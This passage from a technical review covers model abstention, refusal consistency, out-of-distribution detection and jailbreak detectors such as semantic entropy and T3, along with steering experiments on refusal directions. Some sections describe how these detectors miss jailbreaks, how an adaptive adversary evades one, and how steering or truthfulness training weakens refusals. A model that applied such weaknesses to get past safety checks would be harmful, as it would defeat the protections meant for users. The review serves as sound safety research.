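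The two Llama 2 models refused 59% and 62% of these supposedly harmless prompts. The other seven, which included GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's o3 and models from the Mistral and Qwen families, refused between 2% and 8%. This matters for the 2024 result on harmful requests, because Llama 2 was the model that Tomani and colleagues tested. Refusal seems to have been close to a default response for it whenever a prompt looked risky, which would make any other response stand out. A newer model that refuses less readily may not give such a clear signal. (Anonto and colleagues put a safety instruction around every prompt, so the refusal rates in ordinary use may be lower.)

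To measure inconsistency, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Their score combines differences in token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), token probabilities and the predictability of the whole prompt. The share of refused prompts that scored at least 0.75 was about 50% for the Llama 2 models, 41% for Mistral 7B and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B, although Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often.

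These percentages exaggerate the differences between models, and they do not measure the share of prompts where a paraphrase changed the decision. The average score was 0.74 for Mistral 7B and 0.67 for Qwen 3 8B, both with a standard deviation below 0.04. Because the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average, a modest difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in the percentages. The prompts also needed only moderate similarity to count as paraphrases, so some pairs may differ enough in meaning to justify different decisions.

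The model most often refused paraphrases that looked risky, at 9.8%, but only 28% of those refusals had inconsistency scores above the cut-off. It refused just 4.2% of low-risk paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning and wording, but 59% of those refusals were above the cut-off.

### Semantic entropy as a detector of harmful requests

A system could also try to recognize a harmful request by how much the model's answers to it vary. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a test of this idea by AI agents. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran them and wrote a paper on the results. Trehan and Chopra say AI did at least 95% of the design, execution and writing. This was the only one of their four attempts at automated research that produced a finished paper.

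*The Consistency Confound: Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection* found that semantic entropy did not reliably detect jailbreaks. The proposed reason, as the title indicates, is that if safety training makes a model respond to harmful requests in much the same way every time, all its responses fall into one group and the entropy is close to zero.

This is compatible with the Llama 2 results, because a uniform refusal counts differently in the two experiments. Tomani and colleagues were looking for unsafe responses, so it was correct to release a confident refusal. A detector of harmful requests has to flag the request even if the model refuses it, so a confident refusal counts as a miss. That miss is harmless by itself, since the user still gets a refusal, but entropy is just as low when the model complies every time, which is dangerous.

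The evidence is fairly weak, however. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper after review by three AI reviewers and one human. The reviewers found the negative result clear but objected that the test used an unusual variant of semantic entropy, few model families and mostly simple baselines. The agents also failed to notice that some of the output was degenerate until a person intervened.

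#### Entropy trends within the prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty while the model reads the prompt, before it generates anything. They computed the entropy of a middle layer's next-token prediction at each token and measured whether it tended to rise or fall over the prompt. A falling trend indicated a harmful prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but in Gemma-7b a rising trend did.

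A rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.80 for Llama, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma. The direction, meaning whether a higher or lower correlation indicates harm, was set separately for each model. Applying Gemma's direction to Llama would give an AUROC of 0.20, and the detector would mostly flag harmless prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues note that further training could also change a model's direction.

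The separation disappeared when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. A simpler trend measure, the share of steps on which entropy moved in the "harmful" direction, had reached an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama and Qwen on ordinary prompts. Against harmless prompts that other researchers wrote to look harmful, its AUROC fell to about 0.35 for both models, so the harmless prompt scored as more harmful in roughly two out of three pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether its meaning is harmful. They did not check whether any of the prompts led to a harmful answer.

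Both sampling and this trend measure use the model's existing behavior. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) instead train a small detector on the model's internal activations, using an approach inspired by semantic entropy. The detector needs only one pass through the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate several answers.

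### Letting a safety classifier vote

A system can run a safety classifier several times on one answer instead of comparing several answers. Each run votes on whether the answer is harmful, so the classifier can reject a harmful answer even if the answering model would give it every time.

As with votes between answers, this helps only if the mistakes vary between runs. A classifier that misses the same 10% of harmful answers on every run will still miss them after any number of votes. Llama Guard, for example, labeled all the AutoDAN responses as safe, including the 7.5% that the human judges considered unsafe, and nothing suggests that running it again would have changed this.

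Larsen's data allow a comparison of the two types of mistake. When Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled identical responses more than once, its labels differed in 0.4% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. It disagreed much more often with a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude labeled as full compliance, the Llama judge labeled 940, almost a third, as refusals. The reverse happened only six times. Without human labels it is unclear which judge was right, but such a one-sided disagreement looks like a difference in standards, which more votes from either judge would not remove.

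*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single pass of a language model was as accurate as voting over several samples in a related task, detecting deceptive proposals in organizations whose members vote on blockchain transactions. Such a proposal can have a harmless description but contain code that steals funds, so the model compares the description with what the code does when executed. The detector found 98.3% of the deceptive proposals on average, and 81.7% of those it flagged were deceptive.

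Changing the question helped more. When Cai and colleagues asked the model for an overall verdict, it missed many of the mismatches. Both measures improved substantially when they required it to find a passage in the description that justified each action of the code. This may not carry over to chatbot answers, which usually come without a separate description of what they do. Adding votes does not help against an input that misleads the classifier every time, and an adversary with partial knowledge of this detector succeeded in about a fifth of its attacks.

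## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system can also withhold an answer because the input is unlike the model's training data, however confident the model is. Such an input is called out-of-distribution. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated recognising these inputs as a separate problem from predicting errors, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the problem.

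A model can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The classifier had to divide all its probability among the ten digits, with no option for "not a digit". A model can also be unsure about familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that image classifiers were unsure about photographs of several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training images. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

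Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model which they had trained on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 92% of inputs from each of two other datasets. One of those datasets poses the same kind of question as the training data, so BART's confidence there may have been justified, since unfamiliar inputs can still be easy.

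### What counts as unfamiliar

Large language models are trained on much of the public internet, and outsiders can seldom check exactly what the training data included. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then adding typos to the test inputs. For larger models, researchers usually choose a set of reference texts instead. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, defines an out-of-distribution input as one that differs from the deployment reference, rather than one absent from the training data. By this definition, a sonnet is unfamiliar to a tax-advice service even if the underlying model was trained on thousands of sonnets.

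Inputs can be unfamiliar in topic, format or language. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a language model's performance can drop abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Changes in format can be much smaller. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) counts as out-of-distribution both a 128-word passage, when the earlier passages had 10 to 64 words, and a math question with an extra option E that reads "The correct answer is A".

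Questions about facts newer than the training data are a different problem, because they can look ordinary. "Who is the finance minister?" has the same wording before and after a reshuffle, so a score computed only from the question can't detect that the answer has changed.

### Probability, perplexity and distance

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class, as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The classifier was highly confident on noise but even more confident on most real digits, so the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. It did worse when inputs differed only subtly from the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but 0.61 on weblogs, where the average maximum probability was 93%.

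The system flags prompts with high perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the prompt's token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if every token has probability 0.01, it is 100. Perplexity carries the same information as the length-normalised likelihood used for answers. Because it measures how predictable the text is, a strange prompt that repeats itself can have low perplexity and be treated as familiar.

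Li and colleagues illustrate a more general objection with numbers instead of text. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar mean far below 0 always rates the larger of two numbers as less familiar, and its AUROC is 0.92. The less accurate model detects unfamiliar inputs better because they tend to be larger in this example. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like can't choose the best score in advance.

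Distance scores use the model's internal representation of the input, which is a list of numbers computed for each token. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, computed them as follows:

1. Run a sample of training texts through the model and average each text's token vectors, so that every text becomes one vector.
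2. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction.
3. Average the new input's token vectors into a vector $z$ and compute the Mahalanobis distance, $(z-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.
4. Compute the same distance to a broad sample of web text and subtract it. The result is the relative Mahalanobis distance, and a positive value suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

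The covariance matrix gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training texts vary little. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10. Computing these scores requires access to the model's hidden layers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that many language models do not provide this access.

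### Selective generation in 2022

Ren and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, tested these scores on two models, one that summarised BBC news articles and one that translated English into French. Both were small and specialised by current standards. The summariser sometimes failed badly on unfamiliar inputs, for example by returning "All images are copyrighted" as the summary of a CNN article.

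The perplexity of the summary was not a useful signal for detecting CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.42, so the model tended to be more confident on these articles than on BBC articles. The relative distance of the summary's representation reached an AUROC of 0.96. On forum posts and chat dialogues, which differ more from news, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.91 for perplexity and 0.99 or more for relative distance.

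Ren and colleagues tested whether the scores also predicted bad summaries by having people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the ranking by score with the ranking by human rating using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
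| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, added as percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The figure for perplexity fell to 0.068 on one of the unfamiliar sources, a set of chat dialogues. The combined score gave the highest average quality at almost every rate of abstention. But distance was almost no help in identifying which BBC summaries were good. Much of its success on the mixed set may come from distinguishing between sources, since summaries of some sources were worse on average.

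The translation test shows that recognising unfamiliar sources and predicting quality can also conflict. No score separated legal texts from familiar ones, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51. But the model translated legal texts well, so a system that withheld translations of unfamiliar sources would have discarded some of the model's best translations.

### Tests on newer models

The scores do not rank in the same order on every model. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested them on Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model. Across five kinds of unfamiliar text, the average AUROC was 0.78 for perplexity, 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.87 for a new method. When the new method was set to correctly identify 95% of one group of texts, familiar or unfamiliar, it still misclassified an average of 56% of the other group.

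Saghir examined models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters and found that text length explained much of the apparent success of one existing score. The score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. On jailbreak prompts, the AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

Saghir built a distance score from changes between the model's layers, but it ranked toxic and hateful messages as more familiar than harmless ones. On held-out messages of similar length, its AUROC was 0.457 for toxic conversations, which is compatible with chance, and 0.444 for hate speech. A classifier trained on labeled examples using the same features reached 0.656 and 0.644, so the features contained some information about harm.

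Saghir explains this by writing a group's average squared distance from the reference as the sum of its center's squared distance from the reference and the group's spread around that center. Suppose harmless messages are centered on the reference with a spread of 9, while hateful ones have a center at squared distance 4 and a spread of 1. The averages are 9 and 5, so the hateful messages look more familiar. This reversal did not occur for spam, which the same score ranked correctly, with an AUROC of 0.74 on held-out messages.

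*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its detector, T3, doesn't need access to the answering model. It converts each prompt into vectors with three embedding models, compares these with the vectors of about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags prompts that fit poorly. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, one version of T3 wrongly flagged between 2% and 19% of harmless prompts on six toxicity and hate-speech sets, while most older distance scores wrongly flagged more than 90%.

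Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 raised 37 times fewer false alarms than the best baseline on one of these sets, OffensEval. They compare T3's rate of 2% with 75% for a classifier called DuoGuard, but the commercial Perspective API had a lower rate than DuoGuard in their own results, at 52%. On another set, Civil Comments, Perspective had fewer false alarms than T3, 14% against 17%.

A larger problem is that the harmful texts came from the test sets and the harmless ones from the instruction collections. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector that flagged every tweet would do very well. The multilingual tests have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more in over 14 languages after training only on harmless English text, but a detector that flagged all non-English text would also score highly on the other languages. Testing whether T3 recognises harm would require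 harmless tweets and harmless prompts in other languages, such as German.

T3 did worse where the harmful prompts looked more like ordinary requests. On three collections of harmful requests, its false alarm rate at the same 95% setting was 16% to 17% for AdvBench, 59% to 67% for HarmBench and 59% to 68% for MaliciousInstruct. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language, but their results suggest that many harmful prompts don't deviate enough for T3 to detect them.

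### Asking for help far from known inputs

A theory of unfamiliar inputs must also cover what the system should do after recognising one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent for which a single mistake may be irreparable. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of its own.

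The central assumption is that similar inputs call for similar actions. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the payoff of action $y$, then for any two inputs

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. Copying what the mentor did for a nearby input can therefore cost only a little.

The agent maintains a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It picks a policy and finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the policy now proposes. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the action. It also asks for help at random in some rounds to keep the weights up to date.

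The guarantee holds because the agent makes few mistakes and each adds little regret. If the agent makes $M$ mistakes and never acts beyond a distance $r$ from a known input, its regret is at most $MLr$. For one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, $M$ grows as $T^{1/3}$ while $r$ shrinks as $T^{-2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each at a distance of at most 0.0001, so its regret is at most about $0.01L$. As $T$ grows, the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

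This works only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that otherwise an agent that asks the mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the right action vary unpredictably between them. The agent has no information about most sections and must guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

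The number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and extended the theory to agents that must also earn a high reward and whose actions permanently change their later situations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give the following shares of a million rounds in which the agent asks for help.

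| Dimension of the input | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

These are worst-case bounds, and real inputs may vary in far fewer directions than their representation has dimensions. Still, one of the embedding models that Ganguly and colleagues used produces 1,024-dimensional vectors, for which the theory gives almost no guarantee of independence from the mentor.

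### Which assumptions fail for language models

A small change in wording can reverse the right answer, as when "not" is added to a question or a child's weight is changed from 30 kg to 3 kg. The 2025 paper discusses a comparable case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. A good representation would put a spot of 3.1 mm far from one of 3 mm. The agent needs to measure distances in that representation, but doesn't need to know the representation itself. Saghir's results give little reason to think that distances inside a language model already serve this purpose.

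Unlike conformal guarantees, the theory allows new inputs to differ from old ones, but it requires either that the inputs be spread out, so that an attacker cannot keep sending the same few prompts, or that the class of policies be learnable against any sequence of inputs. Even simple cut-off rules, such as "act if the number is above some value", fail the second condition. Nobody has shown that the right responses to open-ended requests form a learnable class.

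The mentor is also hard to provide. The theory assumes a mentor who answers before the agent acts, and the guarantee is only useful if the mentor is almost always safe. A hospital might have such a person on duty, but a chatbot with millions of users does not. The agent must also learn from each answer, whereas a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights until its next release.

### Most unfamiliar inputs are harmless

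Unfamiliar inputs do cause errors. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that read images, GPT-4o scored 93 on familiar images and between 42 and 58 on unfamiliar ones. But the experiments on harmful text measured how well a score separates two groups of inputs, not how many harmful answers abstaining would prevent. A model might have refused many of the flagged prompts anyway. Ren and colleagues' study comes closest to showing a benefit because people rated the outputs, but it measured the quality of summaries rather than harm.

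Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 50,000 are unfamiliar and 100 are harmful, and half of the harmful ones are unfamiliar. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag 50 harmful prompts and 49,950 harmless ones, and miss the other 50 harmful prompts. These errors would occur even with perfect detection because the detector identifies unfamiliar prompts, not harmful ones. The false alarms would mostly affect people who write in less common languages, use specialist terms or make many typing errors.

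For many such users, a model that handles their input correctly is better than one that recognises it as unusual. Li and colleagues found that the two aims can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

Flagging an unfamiliar input is easier to justify when the reference data show the limits of what a particular component can handle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures how far a prompt lies from a safety classifier's training data, using the smaller of the prompt's distances to the safe and the unsafe examples. A large distance means that the classifier has seen little like the prompt, which is a reason to have something else check it, but does not mean that the prompt is harmful.

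## What happens inside the model when it abstains

When a system applies a confidence threshold, software outside the model computes a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is too low. A model can also abstain on its own by replying that it doesn't know. This reply might depend on the model's confidence in its best answer, or the model might have learned to express doubt after certain kinds of question, such as questions about obscure prizes. In the second case, "I don't know" would be weak evidence that the model's answer would have been wrong.

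To find out which is the case, researchers examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at every layer. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers took difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, gave each one four possible answers, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the findings apply to models that abstain fairly often.

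In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. Confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

The second phase gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any alternative. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence therefore cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

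These results are evidence that GPT-4o does not merely react to the type of question, although the control for topic and wording was limited because it used ten summary measures that capture only 23% of the variation between questions. But GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only about five points higher than on the full set. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, an external threshold that let through the same share of answers would have raised accuracy to about 94%. The prompt may partly explain this gap, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

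#### Steering confidence up and down

The third phase required access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues used only Gemma, whose weights are public. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions it answered with high confidence, did the same for 25 it answered with low confidence, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly. They then tested the vector on 500 other questions.

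| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Judging from the table, about 51% of the additional answers it gave under high-confidence steering were right, so the answers it had been withholding were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave without steering.

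Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma's choices depend on confidence. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks. With greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than each of the four real answers, so measuring how far probability moved between them is almost the same as measuring abstention. The steering vector may also partly represent a tendency to avoid the abstention option, because "high confidence" was defined as a large gap between the best answer and that option.

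#### Telling the model what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o's abstentions depended on both the threshold and its own confidence, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. But it was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

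At first the instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will apply that threshold, or any threshold.

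The models also rated their confidence in words after the first phase. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they still helped to predict abstention in all four models. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the answer, though this does not make the decision more accurate. Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its token probabilities. These results provide no reason to expect a model to abstain when it is confident in a false answer, which sometimes happens even when the model can give the right one.

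### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

A model may also withhold an answer because the question is ambiguous or the request is harmful. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) looks for a separate direction in the activations for each of these reasons and for missing knowledge. It uses pairs of prompts. Each pair shares a template and differs only in the part that should make the model abstain. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. Another asks who wrote a novel, using a real title in one prompt and an invented one in the other. A third requests a tutorial on planning meals in one prompt and on picking a lock in the other.

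For each reason $p$, they averaged the activations over 64 prompts that call for abstention and over their 64 counterparts, and subtracted:

$$r_p = \bar{x}_p^{\,+} - \bar{x}_p^{\,-}$$

They scaled the result to length 1, giving $\hat{r}_p$, and steered the model by replacing the activations $x$ at one layer with $x + m\,\hat{r}_p$. A positive $m$ should make the model abstain more and a negative $m$ less.

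The main tests used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and 128 new pairs for each reason for abstaining. Subtracting a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain less on prompts that called for abstention, for all three reasons. Adding it increased abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. It couldn't increase refusals of harmful requests because the model already refused them all. But adding it also made the model withhold answers to ordinary questions, so steering worked more like moving the threshold for abstaining than like improving the score compared with that threshold. Random vectors had no clear effect, so the results depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

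#### Why steering one kind affects the others

Steering with the missing-knowledge direction changed abstention on ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The harm direction changed it on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things, while the ambiguity direction changed it on questions about invented things but not on harmful requests. In one example, the model at first responded that it could not recall an invented film character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it answered that she was played by an actress who does not exist.

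A likely explanation is that the directions overlap. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.19 between the most effective directions for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These values are small, but the similarity between random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. At a similarity of 0.19, a push of 16 units along the harm direction is also a push of about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction, and pushes of 2 to 4 units already had noticeable effects. Overlap can't explain why some effects are one-way, because cosine similarity is symmetric, so later layers must process the directions differently.

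In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap between the directions for missing knowledge and harm. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Their prompts may account for much of the difference. Both kinds of prompt shared a topic and a form. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models refused, with counterparts that all six answered. Their directions may therefore contain more of the refusal itself and less of the reason for it.

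They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones could separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the questions and tested on the requests was only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The activations for harmful requests seem to contain most of what the two kinds of input have in common, along with information specific to harm that a probe trained on unanswerable questions doesn't learn.

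### Whether training for one kind changes the others

If the directions for abstention and refusal overlap, training a model to say "I don't know" more often could also make it refuse more harmless requests, and training it to refuse less could make it invent more facts. Steering experiments do not establish this, because they shift the model's activations in the same direction on every prompt. Training adjusts the weights over many examples and could in principle teach the model to treat the two cases separately.

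Son and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained models for both kinds of refusal and varied the order. Models trained first on missing knowledge and then on safety learned both and kept their general abilities. Models trained in the reverse order refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The two kinds of training interact, but comparing the orders doesn't isolate the effect of either one on the other.

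Training for truthfulness may also conflict with safety. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, steered Llama-3-8B towards truthful answers and found that it also complied with more harmful requests, especially when the steering was strong. They traced this to certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute to both false answers and refusals. They also report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals for the same reason. However, truthfulness in this study meant giving correct answers, and a model can give more correct answers without abstaining more.

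The inference is therefore plausible, but the size and even the sign of the effect probably depend on the training data and the order of training. A developer who trains a model to abstain on questions it can't answer should then measure again how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests.

### Answering despite signs that a question has no answer

Models often answer questions that have no answer. This could happen because nothing in the activations distinguishes such questions from ordinary ones, or because the information is there but has too little influence on the output. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined this in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They compared the logits of the first token of the reply:

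$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here $A$ contains tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In one example, the margin on an unanswerable question was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time.

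Each component of the model adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed all the gates open or all of them shut. A median of 5.2% of the components had gates that resisted this pressure. Among these, the components that favor answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain often arrives too late and is too weak to reverse the build-up towards an answer.

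The interventions only partly support this account. With the abstaining components moderately amplified, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but abstained on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy stays at 69%, though it should have risen if the signal were merely too weak. Disabling the components that favor answering also made the models answer *more* often, so the names of the two groups don't fully describe what they do.

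A small classifier that read the contributions of these components separately does provide evidence that the models contain unused information. It was 81% accurate at judging whether a question was answerable, 12 points better than the margin, and it reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. An existing detector that uses the model's full activations reached about 79%, so the useful information isn't confined to this circuit. On the same task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.53, and agreement between several models scored 0.67.

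#### Reasoning models and unsolvable problems

A model can fail to abstain even when long reasoning gives it more opportunity to notice that a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but most of them failed to do so on more than half of the problems. Some made up the missing information, such as a handling charge that the problem never mentioned. Others repeated the same doubts until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

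Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% for most models by the end. They also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could say "I don't know" at one of these points.

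The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" goes further than this evidence supports. A probe shows that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Some of the information may also come from the reasoning text, since after a model writes "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information", its activations will reflect those words. In another test, the prompt revealed that the problem was unanswerable by asking the models to explain why.

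In a more practical test, when the probe indicated that a problem was unsolvable, the system inserted a warning about missing information and told the model to stop if its reasoning depended on any of it. On a separate test set, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. For two of the three models, inserting the warning whenever an interim answer was "I don't know" achieved most of this gain without a probe. For the third, abstention was 74% with the probe and 42% with the "I don't know" trigger.

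### What steering establishes about cause

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because difficult questions affect both. Steering rules this out by changing the activations while the question stays the same. The experiments with Gemma and Qwen therefore show that changing the activations along certain directions is enough to make a model abstain more or less. The model may not use those directions in the same way without steering, and the directions may not represent confidence, ignorance or harm. For example, a vector that only made phrases of doubt more likely could produce many of the same results.

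The interventions are also coarse. Each vector is an average over a few dozen examples and can affect other behavior. When Itai and colleagues raised the strength from 16 to 32, more than 10% of Qwen's responses broke down, for example into repeated tokens. Nguyen and colleagues amplified some components up to 1,000 times, far beyond what occurs in normal operation.

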